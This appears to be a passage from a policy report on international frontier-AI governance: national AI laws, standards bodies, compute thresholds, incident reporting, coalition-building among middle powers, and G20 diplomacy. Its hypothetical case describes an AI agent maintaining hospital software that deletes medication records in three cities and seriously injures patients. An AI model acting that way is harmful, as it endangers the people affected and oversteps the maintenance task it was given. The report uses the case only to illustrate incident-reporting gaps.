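Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. (The paper's conclusion says fifteen, but its table supports sixteen if EU law counts for Germany.) The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Chile, one of the sixteen, has only a bill, and only 85 provisions, or 22%, are binding. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, together more than half, though Brazil's mostly concern courts, elections and crime rather than AI developers.

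The gap is clearest in evaluation. The survey found 136 provisions on it, but only six are in binding law. Ninety allow companies or agencies to test their own systems, and most provisions that call for a safety test don't specify what counts as passing. According to the paper's abstract, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The body of the paper also counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, but under that article companies need only make an effort to have high-impact AI certified before providing it, so the abstract is right in substance.

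The next table shows four rows from the survey. "General" means that the most forceful rule in that area covers AI in general, and "sector" means that it covers only one field, such as finance.

| | Risk assessment | Evaluation | Prohibitions | Incident reports | Provisions | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Sector | General | General | General | 20 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | Sector | General | Sector | Sector | 44 | 12 |
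| Japan | General | General | General | General | 25 | 0 |
| South Korea | General | General | General | Sector | 16 | 8 |

Japan has the most complete row in the table, but none of its provisions are binding. Britain has the most provisions of the four. Twelve are binding, but they come from laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The researchers coded what documents require, not what people do, which matters a lot in Japan. A Japanese expert told them that companies there read a ministry's guidance as an order to "obey". For example, Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to show that they tested a system before release and again after each major update of the model. The guideline isn't law, but a company that ignores it can lose government contracts. The survey would give the same rating to a similar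 guideline that companies in another country ignore.

The framework is also partly based on the AI Act, which helps the EU score well. Its results are quickly going out of date. By mid-November, Australia was preparing to require risk assessments and incident reports by law (김, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*).

### South Korea's AI law

South Korea is the only one of the nineteen states to have written its own binding duties for developers of general-purpose AI. Its law, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers high-impact AI (used in fields such as health care, hiring and lending), labels for AI-generated content, and the safety of "high-performance" AI. Officials said South Korea was the first country to set safety requirements for frontier AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Similar duties had begun five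 months earlier in the EU, which is a bloc rather than a single country.

The safety duties in South Korea's AI law apply only if a model meets three conditions. Its training must have taken at least 10²⁶ operations, it must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A developer whose model meets the computing threshold can therefore argue that it is exempt under the other two conditions. If a model meets all three, its developer has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The law also covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users or markets, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

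*The Law of Stop*, a comparison of legal powers to halt AI systems, notes that South Korea's science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). This power is serious on paper, but the US government's International Trade Administration says the ministry is generally putting off investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, an amount OpenAI earned in less than a minute in 2025. So far, no public evidence links a change in any frontier model to the law.

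South Korea sets out detailed duties in ministerial notices, which rank below the act and its enforcement decree. A draft notice from September 2025 gave companies seven days to report a serious incident, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The August 2026 draft shortens that deadline to 24 hours. Companies must then report on emergency measures within seven days of the first report and give a full account within 15 days of it.

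The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to postpone this notice. One of its complaints is about how the notice treats companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, and a hospital software company adds 0.6 × 10²⁵ by training it further on medical texts. The total, 1.01 × 10²⁶, is above the threshold. If the other two conditions are met, the software company takes on all the safety duties, including for training it knows nothing about, and the original developer has none. The objection is fair, and other countries that copy the threshold would have the same problem.

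### How a technical standard is made

Laws usually leave the details of a safety test open, and technical standards can fill them in, for example by fixing how many attempts testers make and what they record. Most international standards for AI come from SC 42, a joint committee of two organizations, ISO and IEC. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country, including those of India, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and China. A standard normally goes through four stages:

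1. A member proposes it, and the others vote on whether to start work. Several must promise to send experts.
2. The experts, many of whom work for companies, write drafts, and members comment on them.
3. Members vote on a full draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. ISO and IEC publish the standard, after another vote if the text has changed in substance.

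An AI standard typically takes about three years to develop in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. India's vote there counts as much as the American one, which is rare in AI. But experts settle most of the content before the vote, so a country that votes without sending experts has little say in it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses participation in SC 42 as one criterion for rating countries.

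An ISO standard gains legal force when a law or contract refers to it, or when a court uses it to decide whether a company was careless. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist, though it is debatable whether access to an AI model over the internet counts as a good.

Europe has a more direct route. The European Commission asks two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for a particular law. Their joint committee for the AI Act draws on more than 1,000 experts, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume the company meets the corresponding legal requirement unless they find evidence otherwise. Companies can still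 comply in other ways, but few will want to, because they would have to prove compliance from scratch.

India has no vote in the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It can still influence European standards through ISO, because agreements listed in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) let the two bodies cooperate with ISO and IEC and adopt their texts. A standard on handling data for AI took this route, as *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) shows. But the European bodies are writing their own quality management standard instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001, which focuses more on an organization's goals than on risks to the public.

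None of this yet helps much with frontier models. Schwab and colleagues found no European standard for general-purpose models that gives a legal presumption of conformity. The standards in progress mostly concern high-risk uses such as hiring. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the work on robustness, a system's ability to cope with errors and attacks, largely leaves out general-purpose models. The EU's Code of Practice is much more specific, but signing it doesn't give a company that presumption.

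Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an auditor had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor checked how the company manages AI and did not test whether Claude would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic already had a safety framework by then, so the standard may have changed its documentation more than its models. A standard that set pass marks for dangerous abilities would matter more, but it would take three years to draft, and by then hardly anyone would still use the models it described. It would be better to put the test methods in a standard and let regulators update the pass marks.

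### What governments could align

Of the 101 documents in the survey, only 42 define general-purpose AI or something similar. Most jurisdictions that define it describe what a model is or produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a training compute threshold, and their thresholds differ. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU, but falls below the threshold for South Korea's safety duties.

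The EU and South Korea could agree on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is also California's figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation that the EU adopt this number and review it regularly. But raising the EU's threshold would free some developers from duties they have now. The rules still wouldn't be equal, because regulators rely on companies' own figures, as the paper notes, and companies can count differently. The Korean draft counts further training and data processing, but lets a company leave out computing that didn't really improve the model. A shared method of counting would therefore be a better first step than a shared number. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that AI safety institutes decide both, and add other measures if needed.

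**Evaluation methods.** Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of completing a difficult cyberattack on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A minister who sees both figures may think they describe different models. The joint tests run by the network of institutes found similar problems. Institutes can use different tests, but they should all report the number of attempts, the computing limit, the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards were on.

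Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. In 1981, OECD members agreed to accept each other's chemical safety data if the testing laboratory follows common methods and its government inspects it. India has been a full participant since 2011, although it isn't an OECD member. Each country still decides whether to allow a chemical.

For AI, the EU could accept a test by Britain's or Singapore's institute as the independent evaluation that the Code of Practice usually requires. The developer would save time, and the EU's small AI Office could spend its time on questions the test didn't cover. No such agreement for frontier models seems to exist yet. It would be harder than for chemicals, which stay the same after testing. A developer can change a model or its filters the next day, so the agreement would have to specify which changes require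 a new test.

If EU regulators also accepted an Indian test of a model's safeguards in Hindi and Tamil, developers would have more reason to give India early access to their models, and India would have more reason to build up its own AI safety institute.

### One incident in three countries

A hypothetical case shows what a common incident report would change. An American developer sells a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. An AI agent that uses the model to maintain hospital software deletes medication records in Munich, Pune and Busan. In each city, one patient gets the wrong dose and is seriously injured. The hospitals and the developer find out at 9 am on a Monday.

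| | EU | India | South Korea (draft notice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports the incident | Developer | Hospital | Developer |
| Who receives the report | AI Office | CERT-In | Science ministry |
| First report due | Within 15 days, if the developer signed the Code | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Latest time | Tuesday, 15 days later | Monday, 3 pm | Tuesday, 9 am |

Regulators in Brussels could therefore learn of the injuries two weeks after those in Seoul without anyone breaking a clear deadline. In Pune, the hospital has to report the tampering with its computers, but it may not know that an AI model was responsible, and the developer has no clear duty to tell the Indian government. If the Korean notice isn't in force, the developer may not have to report in Seoul either, because the act itself doesn't set up a channel for such reports.

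Each government may therefore know about only one injured patient. Schwab and colleagues found no institution in their sample responsible for combining reports about several models or companies. They also found no binding duty to report a near miss, so if a nurse in Busan had noticed the missing records in time, South Korea might never have learned of the problem.

With a shared form, the developer would send one short report to all three governments within 24 hours. It would include the model and its version, what the agent did, the countries affected and whether the agent was still running. CERT-In would attach the hospital's report under the same case number. The developer would later add the cause, the full extent of the harm and any repairs it had made. Governments could base the form on the 29 criteria the OECD has already proposed for such reports. They would need to keep some details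 confidential, such as instructions that could make other agents do the same thing.

By Tuesday morning, officials in Brussels, Delhi and Seoul would all know that three patients had been injured and that the same model was involved each time. They could ask the developer to pause the agent everywhere, and a joint request from three large markets would be harder to ignore than a question from one hospital.

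The form can't oblige developers to use it, so India would first have to require them to report, and the EU would have to ask for an early notice within 24 hours. India's guidelines propose an incident database that wouldn't be used to punish those who report, which could make companies more open. The EU couldn't easily offer the same protection, because its AI Office both receives reports and proposes fines.

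### Would common standards be weak ones?

When several countries have to agree, the most reluctant one can hold the others back. Companies can also call for "alignment" when they want weaker rules. BSA wants South Korea to bring its 24-hour incident-reporting deadline closer to the longer ones in the EU and California, and to drop the fixed deadline for the final report, but it doesn't suggest that the EU move closer to South Korea. It also relies on California's usual 15-day deadline, although California allows only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require a report within 72 hours from 2027, according to 김 (2026), in *중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화*, so countries could also align with strict rules.

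Agreements to recognize other countries' certificates can narrow over time, as one did in computer security. About thirty countries, including India, Japan, South Korea and the United States, recognize each other's certificates for secure products under an arrangement called Common Criteria. They used to accept certificates up to the fourth of seven levels, but since 2014 they have generally accepted only the first two, unless the product meets requirements that members wrote together. Governments that want stricter checks have to do them at home or with a smaller group they trust.

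The risk of weakening national rules is much less serious for some kinds of alignment than for others. Countries can adopt a common form or counting method without relaxing their deadlines or thresholds, but a single threshold forces some of them to relax theirs unless everyone adopts the strictest one. Middle powers could reduce the risk by treating a common standard as a minimum and by recognizing each other's test results rather than each other's approvals. For example, if Singapore's test found that a model gives dangerous help with a virus, Singapore might allow the model with a warning, while the EU might use the same result to refuse it.

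Another common objection is that standards favor large companies, partly because those companies help write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that just over half the members of the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. Microsoft can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, which a patients' group in Pune can't afford. Governments could pay for independent experts and people from poorer countries to attend. This would cost far less than building data centers, though the companies would still have the advantage of knowing their own models best.

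Compliance also costs small companies relatively more. A $2 million audit would take about 0.015% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. A high computing threshold protects most start-ups from this, since training a model above 10²⁶ operations costs far more than the audit. But it doesn't protect the hospital software company whose changes bring someone else's model above the threshold. A common rule could limit that company's duties to the changes it made and leave the rest with the original developer, as BSA suggests. This would work only if the original developer had duties even when its own training stayed just below the threshold, which BSA doesn't ask for.

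## Organising a coalition of democratic states

A government can adopt a common incident form with very little effort or risk. Adopting a common rule that makes developers test a model differently, or release it later, is riskier, because companies may delay their products and the US government may retaliate. Each government would therefore prefer the others to take those risks.

### Who gains by joining

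In this example with invented numbers, five states consider the same rule on outside testing. Developers will change how they test only for a large enough market, so the rule works only if at least four states hold to it. If it works, all five states gain 10, including any that stayed out, because developers sell the same tested model everywhere. Each state that holds to the rule loses 3, whether or not the rule works.

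| What the others do | Result if a state holds to the rule | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Three others hold to it | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 |
| All four others hold to it | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 |
| Nobody else does | −3 | 0 |
| Three others hold to it, and a superpower offers 8 for staying out | 7 | 8 |
| The same, but holding to the rule costs only 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 |

A group of exactly four is stable. If a member left, the rule would fail and that member would lose its net gain of 7. The fifth state already gets 10 without contributing, so it has no reason to join. Having no members is also stable, because a state that went first would lose 3 and gain nothing. The five states can therefore remain without a rule even though all of them would be better off with four members. Each would also prefer to be the one that stays out, so they may wait for one another for years.

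A treaty can remove the risk of going first by taking effect only when enough states have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had to be ratified by 55 countries, including enough industrialized countries to account for 55% of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions. Meeting these conditions took more than seven years. After the United States refused to join, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

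A superpower that dislikes the rule could offer one member 8 to leave, perhaps as a tariff exemption or early access to a model, and offer the fifth state 8 to stay out. The member would leave, because staying is worth only 7. The fifth state could save the rule by taking the empty place, but it would also get only 7 by joining, so it would stay out. A threat can have the same effect. A tariff that cost a member 8 for as long as it stayed would reduce its payoff from 7 to −1.

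The members can respond by making membership cheaper. If sharing one testing institute, instead of each building their own, cuts the cost from 3 to 1, staying is worth 9 and the offer of 8 is no longer enough. The superpower could raise its offer to 10, but that would cost it more.

Coalition members would differ in size, so a superpower trying to split them would make its best offer to the member the others need most. But governments deal with one another for decades, and one that abandons its partners over AI may get less help from them in the next trade dispute.

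### Washington's draft letter

The US government has drafted something similar to the superpower's offer. In June 2026, 35 countries signed an American declaration on AI's opportunities. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, used the occasion to call digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the same countries. Under the draft, as summarized in Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side* (2026), they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival AI organization, and Washington would exclude those that hedged.

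The Jerusalem Post quotes the central argument: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan, the only country then known to have joined both groups, had alarmed officials in Washington.

The draft rules out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" without mentioning China. Brookings points out that this could also cover a joint effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea that did not involve China. A middle power would then have to ask whether it could stay in Pax Silica and still build anything with its neighbors.

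The letter is limited evidence of American policy, because the draft had no date and Reuters could not find out when or whether the department would send it. How much a country would lose by being excluded also matters. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* describes Pax Silica's offer as access to investment and shared controls, and China's as models that anyone can download. But Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its best models, so China's offer may get worse.

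Finland and the Netherlands, both members of Pax Silica, signed the Paris Call in November, and there is no public sign that Washington punished them for it. Washington apparently tolerates cooperation on safety that requires little of American companies. A rule that delayed an American model would test that tolerance more.

### Five ways to organize

Proposals for a coalition differ mainly in whom they include and what happens to a member that breaks its promises:

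| Form | Members | Who decides | What members give | What they get | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 club with India | G7 states, the EU and India | All, by consensus | Common standards, some public money | Promises of access, a say in standards | Each member's own laws |
| Joint buying | Any willing governments | The buyers, before each purchase | The freedom to make a separate deal | Better terms and more disclosure | Refusing to buy |
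| US-led partnership | The United States and its allies | Mostly Washington | Strict rules at home, a share of the cost | Advanced chips, a part in building models | Loss of chips |
| Treaty open to all | Ideally every country | At first the United States and China | Large training runs, control over chips | Protection from superintelligence | Inspections and sanctions |
| Groups for single tasks | Different for each task | Those who take part | Staff, test results, warnings | The same from others | At most, exclusion |

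**The G7 and India.** AI companies are already paying attention to the G7. During its Évian summit on 17 June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). They proposed that governments share some of the oversight with the companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting, as long as governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards can be enforced. India isn't a G7 member but often attends as a guest, and Prime Minister Modi also called for common standards at Évian, as Digital Watch's *Prime Minister Modi promotes human-centred AI governance at G7* reports.

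Four months earlier, in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) had asked the G7 for "enforceable guarantees" of access to chips, data, models and platforms. The paper has ten authors, from Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and several Western countries. Such guarantees would have to bind the US government as well as the companies, and the G7 has no court that could enforce them. The G7 also decides by consensus, so the United States could block the guarantees itself without having to win over another member.

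**Joint buying.** Bioni and colleagues also want common rules for public purchases of AI, with minimum requirements for transparency, outside audits and the ability to move data to another supplier. Developing countries should be able to meet these requirements too. Suppose a developer makes $40 million a year in profit from each of five governments, and keeping the records they want would cost it $150 million a year. It would refuse if three governments acted together, because it would lose only $120 million in profit, but it would agree if four did, because refusing would lose it $160 million.

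The developer could also tempt a member with a side deal, such as a large discount for one finance ministry. Shared requirements would therefore have to bind buyers as well as sellers. Brookings wants procurement to be "binding and reciprocal", so that suppliers in each member country could count on customers in the others. It also suggests that members jointly stockpile advanced chips and keep their software easy to move between suppliers, which would make them less vulnerable to threats from Washington.

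A group of buyers might also be heard in a crisis. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), the Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated in private for eighteen days in June. India and Britain lobbied Washington separately during that time. They could have made one request on behalf of a much larger market, though the United States would still have made the decision.

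Belfield's 2024 proposal for a US-led partnership offers members the strongest reward. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together, starting with a pilot project. Under a separate chip agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI rules. Belfield thinks a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a company or a single state.

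This would be a good bargain for a middle power that had a real vote. Without one, it would adopt strict rules at home in return for chips that Washington could still withhold. The plan also depends on an American government that wants international rules, and the present one has repeatedly rejected them.

**A treaty open to all.** MIRI's proposed agreement would restrict middle powers much more than most safety proposals would. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Sarvam's largest model, trained with about 7 × 10²³ operations, would fall into this range, and a model trained with twice as much computing would be illegal. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, in a monitored facility. India's whole public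 pool of chips would presumably be subject to inspection.

India would have no vote at first, because an executive council of the United States and China would run the agreement. MIRI expects the council to admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands could ask for a seat because of ASML. India's claim would be weaker, unless the council treated having many AI users as a form of leverage.

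A government would accept these terms only if it thought superintelligence was about as dangerous as nuclear war, a comparison made in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). States let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants, an unprecedented intrusion, because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk. According to the paper, states would also care about the conditions for ending the limits, and would trust conditions that have worked in earlier treaties. The size of a government's lead in AI matters too, since one that is far ahead gives up more by stopping than one that is behind.

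**Groups for single tasks.** William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, prefers a looser approach. Hague (2026) quotes Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who wants a coalition for each issue among "partners who share enough common ground to act together". For example, Britain, Singapore and India could test models in Tamil, while Germany and Japan worked on factory robots. If a country left one group, the others could continue, and a superpower would have to make many separate offers to stop them all.

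Such groups are easy to join because they require little of their members, which also limits what they can achieve. A shared test result doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model, but members can use it in their own regulation. If India's banking regulator and the EU's AI Office received the same warning about a model, each could act on it under its own law.

### Does the United States have to be inside?

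Whether the coalition needs the United States and China depends mainly on what it wants from developers. A ban on training very large models can't work without the United States, because most of the companies concerned and many of their data centers are there. It can't work for long without China either. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, developers in other countries would catch up in a couple of years.

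The EU didn't need American permission to set conditions for selling AI models in Europe, and five governments wouldn't need it to set conditions for buying them. Testing before release depends partly on the US government, because a developer may be willing to give its model to testers in London or Delhi, but Washington showed in June that it can forbid this.

Agreements can influence the United States without including it. Canada led the talks on the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines after governments had failed to agree on a ban by consensus. The United States never joined, but in 2014 it promised not to use such mines outside Korea. President Trump dropped that promise in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and two years later Biden sent mines to Ukraine. The treaty therefore had some influence on American policy, but not enough to prevent reversals after a change of government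 and during a war.

A coalition of middle powers would probably do best to agree on a rule first and let the United States join later. If the United States took part from the beginning, the text might end up as weak as the New Delhi declaration. But members would have to be ready for US retaliation, and some governments would accept a weak text to avoid tariffs.

### What India and the EU have agreed

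India and the EU grew much closer in 2026, partly because of American pressure. On 27 January they concluded free trade negotiations that had begun in 2007. The Wire's *Under Trump's Trade Cloud, India, EU Close Free Trade Agreement Talks* notes that India then faced a 50% American tariff and that Trump had just threatened the EU in the dispute over Greenland. A threat helps to break up a coalition only if a country can escape the threat by leaving the coalition. Neither India nor the EU could have escaped these threats by abandoning the trade talks, because the threats had nothing to do with the talks. The threats also gave both sides a new reason to look for other customers.

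The leaders also agreed on a security and defense partnership. According to New Kerala's *India-EU Summit Forges Deeper Ties with FTA, AI & Security Pacts*, Ursula von der Leyen described human-centric, trustworthy AI as an area where the two sides share core values. The practical plans are more modest and include joint innovation hubs and a partnership for start-ups, as ERA Portal Austria's *EU and India strengthen collaboration on emerging and critical technologies* (2026) reports. The two sides are also considering whether India could join Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, according to the *EU-India Factsheet 2026* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

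India and the EU expected to sign their trade agreement in December 2026. It could take effect by mid-2027 if the European Parliament agrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU FTA Expected to Be Signed in Dec* (2026).

There is no public evidence that this cooperation has changed what any frontier developer does. In principle, a trade agreement could hold an AI coalition together. Suppose a member in the earlier illustration also got trade benefits worth 2, which it would lose if it dropped the testing rule. Staying would then be worth 9, compared with 8 for accepting the superpower's offer. But India has long resisted European attempts to tie trade to labor and environmental standards, and would probably resist a link to AI rules too.

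Funding research jointly would cause less trouble. The EU and India could pay a joint team to test frontier models in Indian languages, and the AI Office could accept the results under a mutual recognition agreement. Europe would contribute its legal powers and India its language specialists. A developer would have reason to cooperate with both, because it sells most of its European subscriptions to companies that worry about the law and has more users in India than anywhere else.

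### Who counts as a democracy

At the January summit, Modi spoke of a partnership based on "shared democratic values", according to the Indian Prime Minister's Office. Some well-known ratings of India's democracy are less favourable. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties, has rated India "partly free" since 2021. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, has classified it as an "electoral autocracy" since the same year, meaning that it holds elections but lacks some of the freedoms that make them fair. The Economist Intelligence Unit's 2024 index rated it a "flawed democracy", the same category as the United States.

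The Indian government called Freedom House's downgrade misleading. In 2022 two economists on the prime minister's advisory council argued that such ratings rely on the opinions of a few anonymous experts. This concern is reasonable, because rating press freedom requires judgment and the same negative news coverage may influence all the experts. V-Dem partly addresses this by asking several experts each question and using a statistical model to adjust for how strictly each one rates, but the model can't correct a bias they all share.

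Judged mainly by its elections, India is a democracy. About 640 million people voted in 2024, and Modi's party lost its majority, which rarely happens to a ruling party in an autocracy. But someone who gives more weight to what happens between elections may hesitate to call India a democracy. The authorities arrested a leading opposition politician a few weeks before the vote. They also cut off the internet somewhere in India 84 times that year, more often than in any other country except Myanmar, according to the campaign group Access Now.

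A democracy test strict enough to exclude India would also exclude Hungary, which votes on EU laws, and Singapore, which organized much of the joint testing described earlier. Freedom House and V-Dem put both countries in the same categories as India in 2025. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, argues that AI will be safer if "a wider range of democratic countries" shapes it. Its examples of middle powers include Singapore but not India, though the foundation says it has no fixed list. Governments have been less selective. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica, and Bahrain signed the Paris Call.

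The coalition still has good reasons to care how a member governs itself. A government could use the coalition's rules on harmful AI to punish a company whose chatbot criticizes the country's leader, as an Indian minister tried to do to Google over Gemini in 2024. Members would also exchange details of software flaws, which a security service could use against journalists. And a free press makes it more likely that outsiders will find out if a government breaks its promises.

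A coalition could deal with these concerns directly, by requiring members to:

- let independent testers publish their results
- protect whistleblowers in AI companies and government
- keep political speech out of the definition of harmful AI
- use shared information about software flaws only for defense.

India, Hungary and the United States would then each have to show that they meet the four conditions, and nobody would have to decide whether India is a democracy. But a country could meet all four while becoming less free in other ways, and its government could use membership to improve its reputation.

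### Rules that China would also follow

A democratic label can help start a coalition. European voters may more easily accept sharing sensitive information with India if their leaders describe it as a fellow democracy. But China trains some of the best models, and a rule that doesn't cover Chinese developers will only partly protect people.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) compares fifteen AI institutions and documents. It scores each one's priorities by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The four that admit members on the basis of shared values average −1.25, while the four open to every state average about +1.1. WAICO, China's new organization, scores +2 and the EU's AI Act scores −2. The paper concludes that WAICO, as China proposed it, would combine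 open membership with a development agenda in a way no existing global organization does.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Two of the four open cases come from China, and without them the average falls to +0.5. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they coded a founding statement written before the organization existed. Still, the government of Kenya or Indonesia might well prefer a group that any state can join over one that first judges its elections.

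If each coalition writes rules only for its own members, the rules may diverge. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing groups led by the G7 and China could split technical standards and disrupt the trade that AI depends on. An Indian company selling software in Berlin and Almaty might then need two sets of tests for the same product.

Past cases suggest that China is more willing to join when the subject is a shared danger. It signed the Bletchley declaration, which focused on severe risks and required no shared values. It also joined the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The founding members were mostly rich democracies, but the group judged countries on their banking rules, not on whether they were democracies. China joined in 2007 and India in 2010, and more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow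 its standards. The group can put a country on a public list, which leads banks elsewhere to check that country's payments more carefully.

AI has no equally effective penalty yet. Public purchasing may be the nearest equivalent. If the Indian, German and Japanese governments bought only models that had passed certain tests, Alibaba would have as much reason as Google to submit its models, whatever the Chinese government thought of the coalition. This would give Chinese developers their first commercial reason to care about foreign safety tests, though people could still download untested Chinese models at home.

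### Britain's year in the chair

Britain will have the next large opportunity to bring these governments together when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has a larger aim, and in September he presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

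Burnham explained the plan to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) names it the "Manchester Compact" and lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
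- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first describes a goal nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The second and third could change what developers do, because a government can see whether a company reports an incident or lets in an outside expert. The fourth is so broad that almost every company would say it already complies.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. This may be the most useful part of the plan, because it would lower the cost of membership in the way the illustration assumes. Kenya or Brazil could take part in serious tests without first hiring a hundred specialists. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defense and the protection of public services, though the government hasn't said how much of it will go to testing.

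Agreeing on any of this in the G20 is difficult because the group works by consensus and includes the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington planned to press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. *Britain’s chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth* (Rogers, 2026) argues that Britain may first have to save the group itself, which the United States boycotted in 2025. Starting with the Commonwealth, as its title suggests, would at least bring in India, Canada, Australia and South Africa, which are all G20 members.

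In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, also for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) writes that Britain can lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the United States and China on board. This is right for a rule that limits how developers build their most powerful models. But requiring both countries' agreement could make the Compact too weak to matter, since each could remove whatever it disliked.

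Britain could reduce this danger by agreeing on a stricter text with willing middle powers early in 2027 and then taking it to the G20. If a superpower blocked it there, the others could still sign. The middle powers could also copy what worked in Seoul by giving companies a specific task and a date. For example, developers could promise that, from January 2028, they will let at least one member's institute test every frontier model before its first release anywhere. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without such a test, so a change in its practice would be easy to see.

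Britain would be a more convincing host if it had such a rule itself. Its institute still depends on AI companies granting access voluntarily, and the government has only proposed wider powers to inspect them. China may also doubt that Britain, as a member of Pax Silica, is an honest broker. India, which joined in February 2026, would face the same doubt, but the two countries could present a draft together with Brazil or South Africa that would be harder to dismiss as a Western plan.
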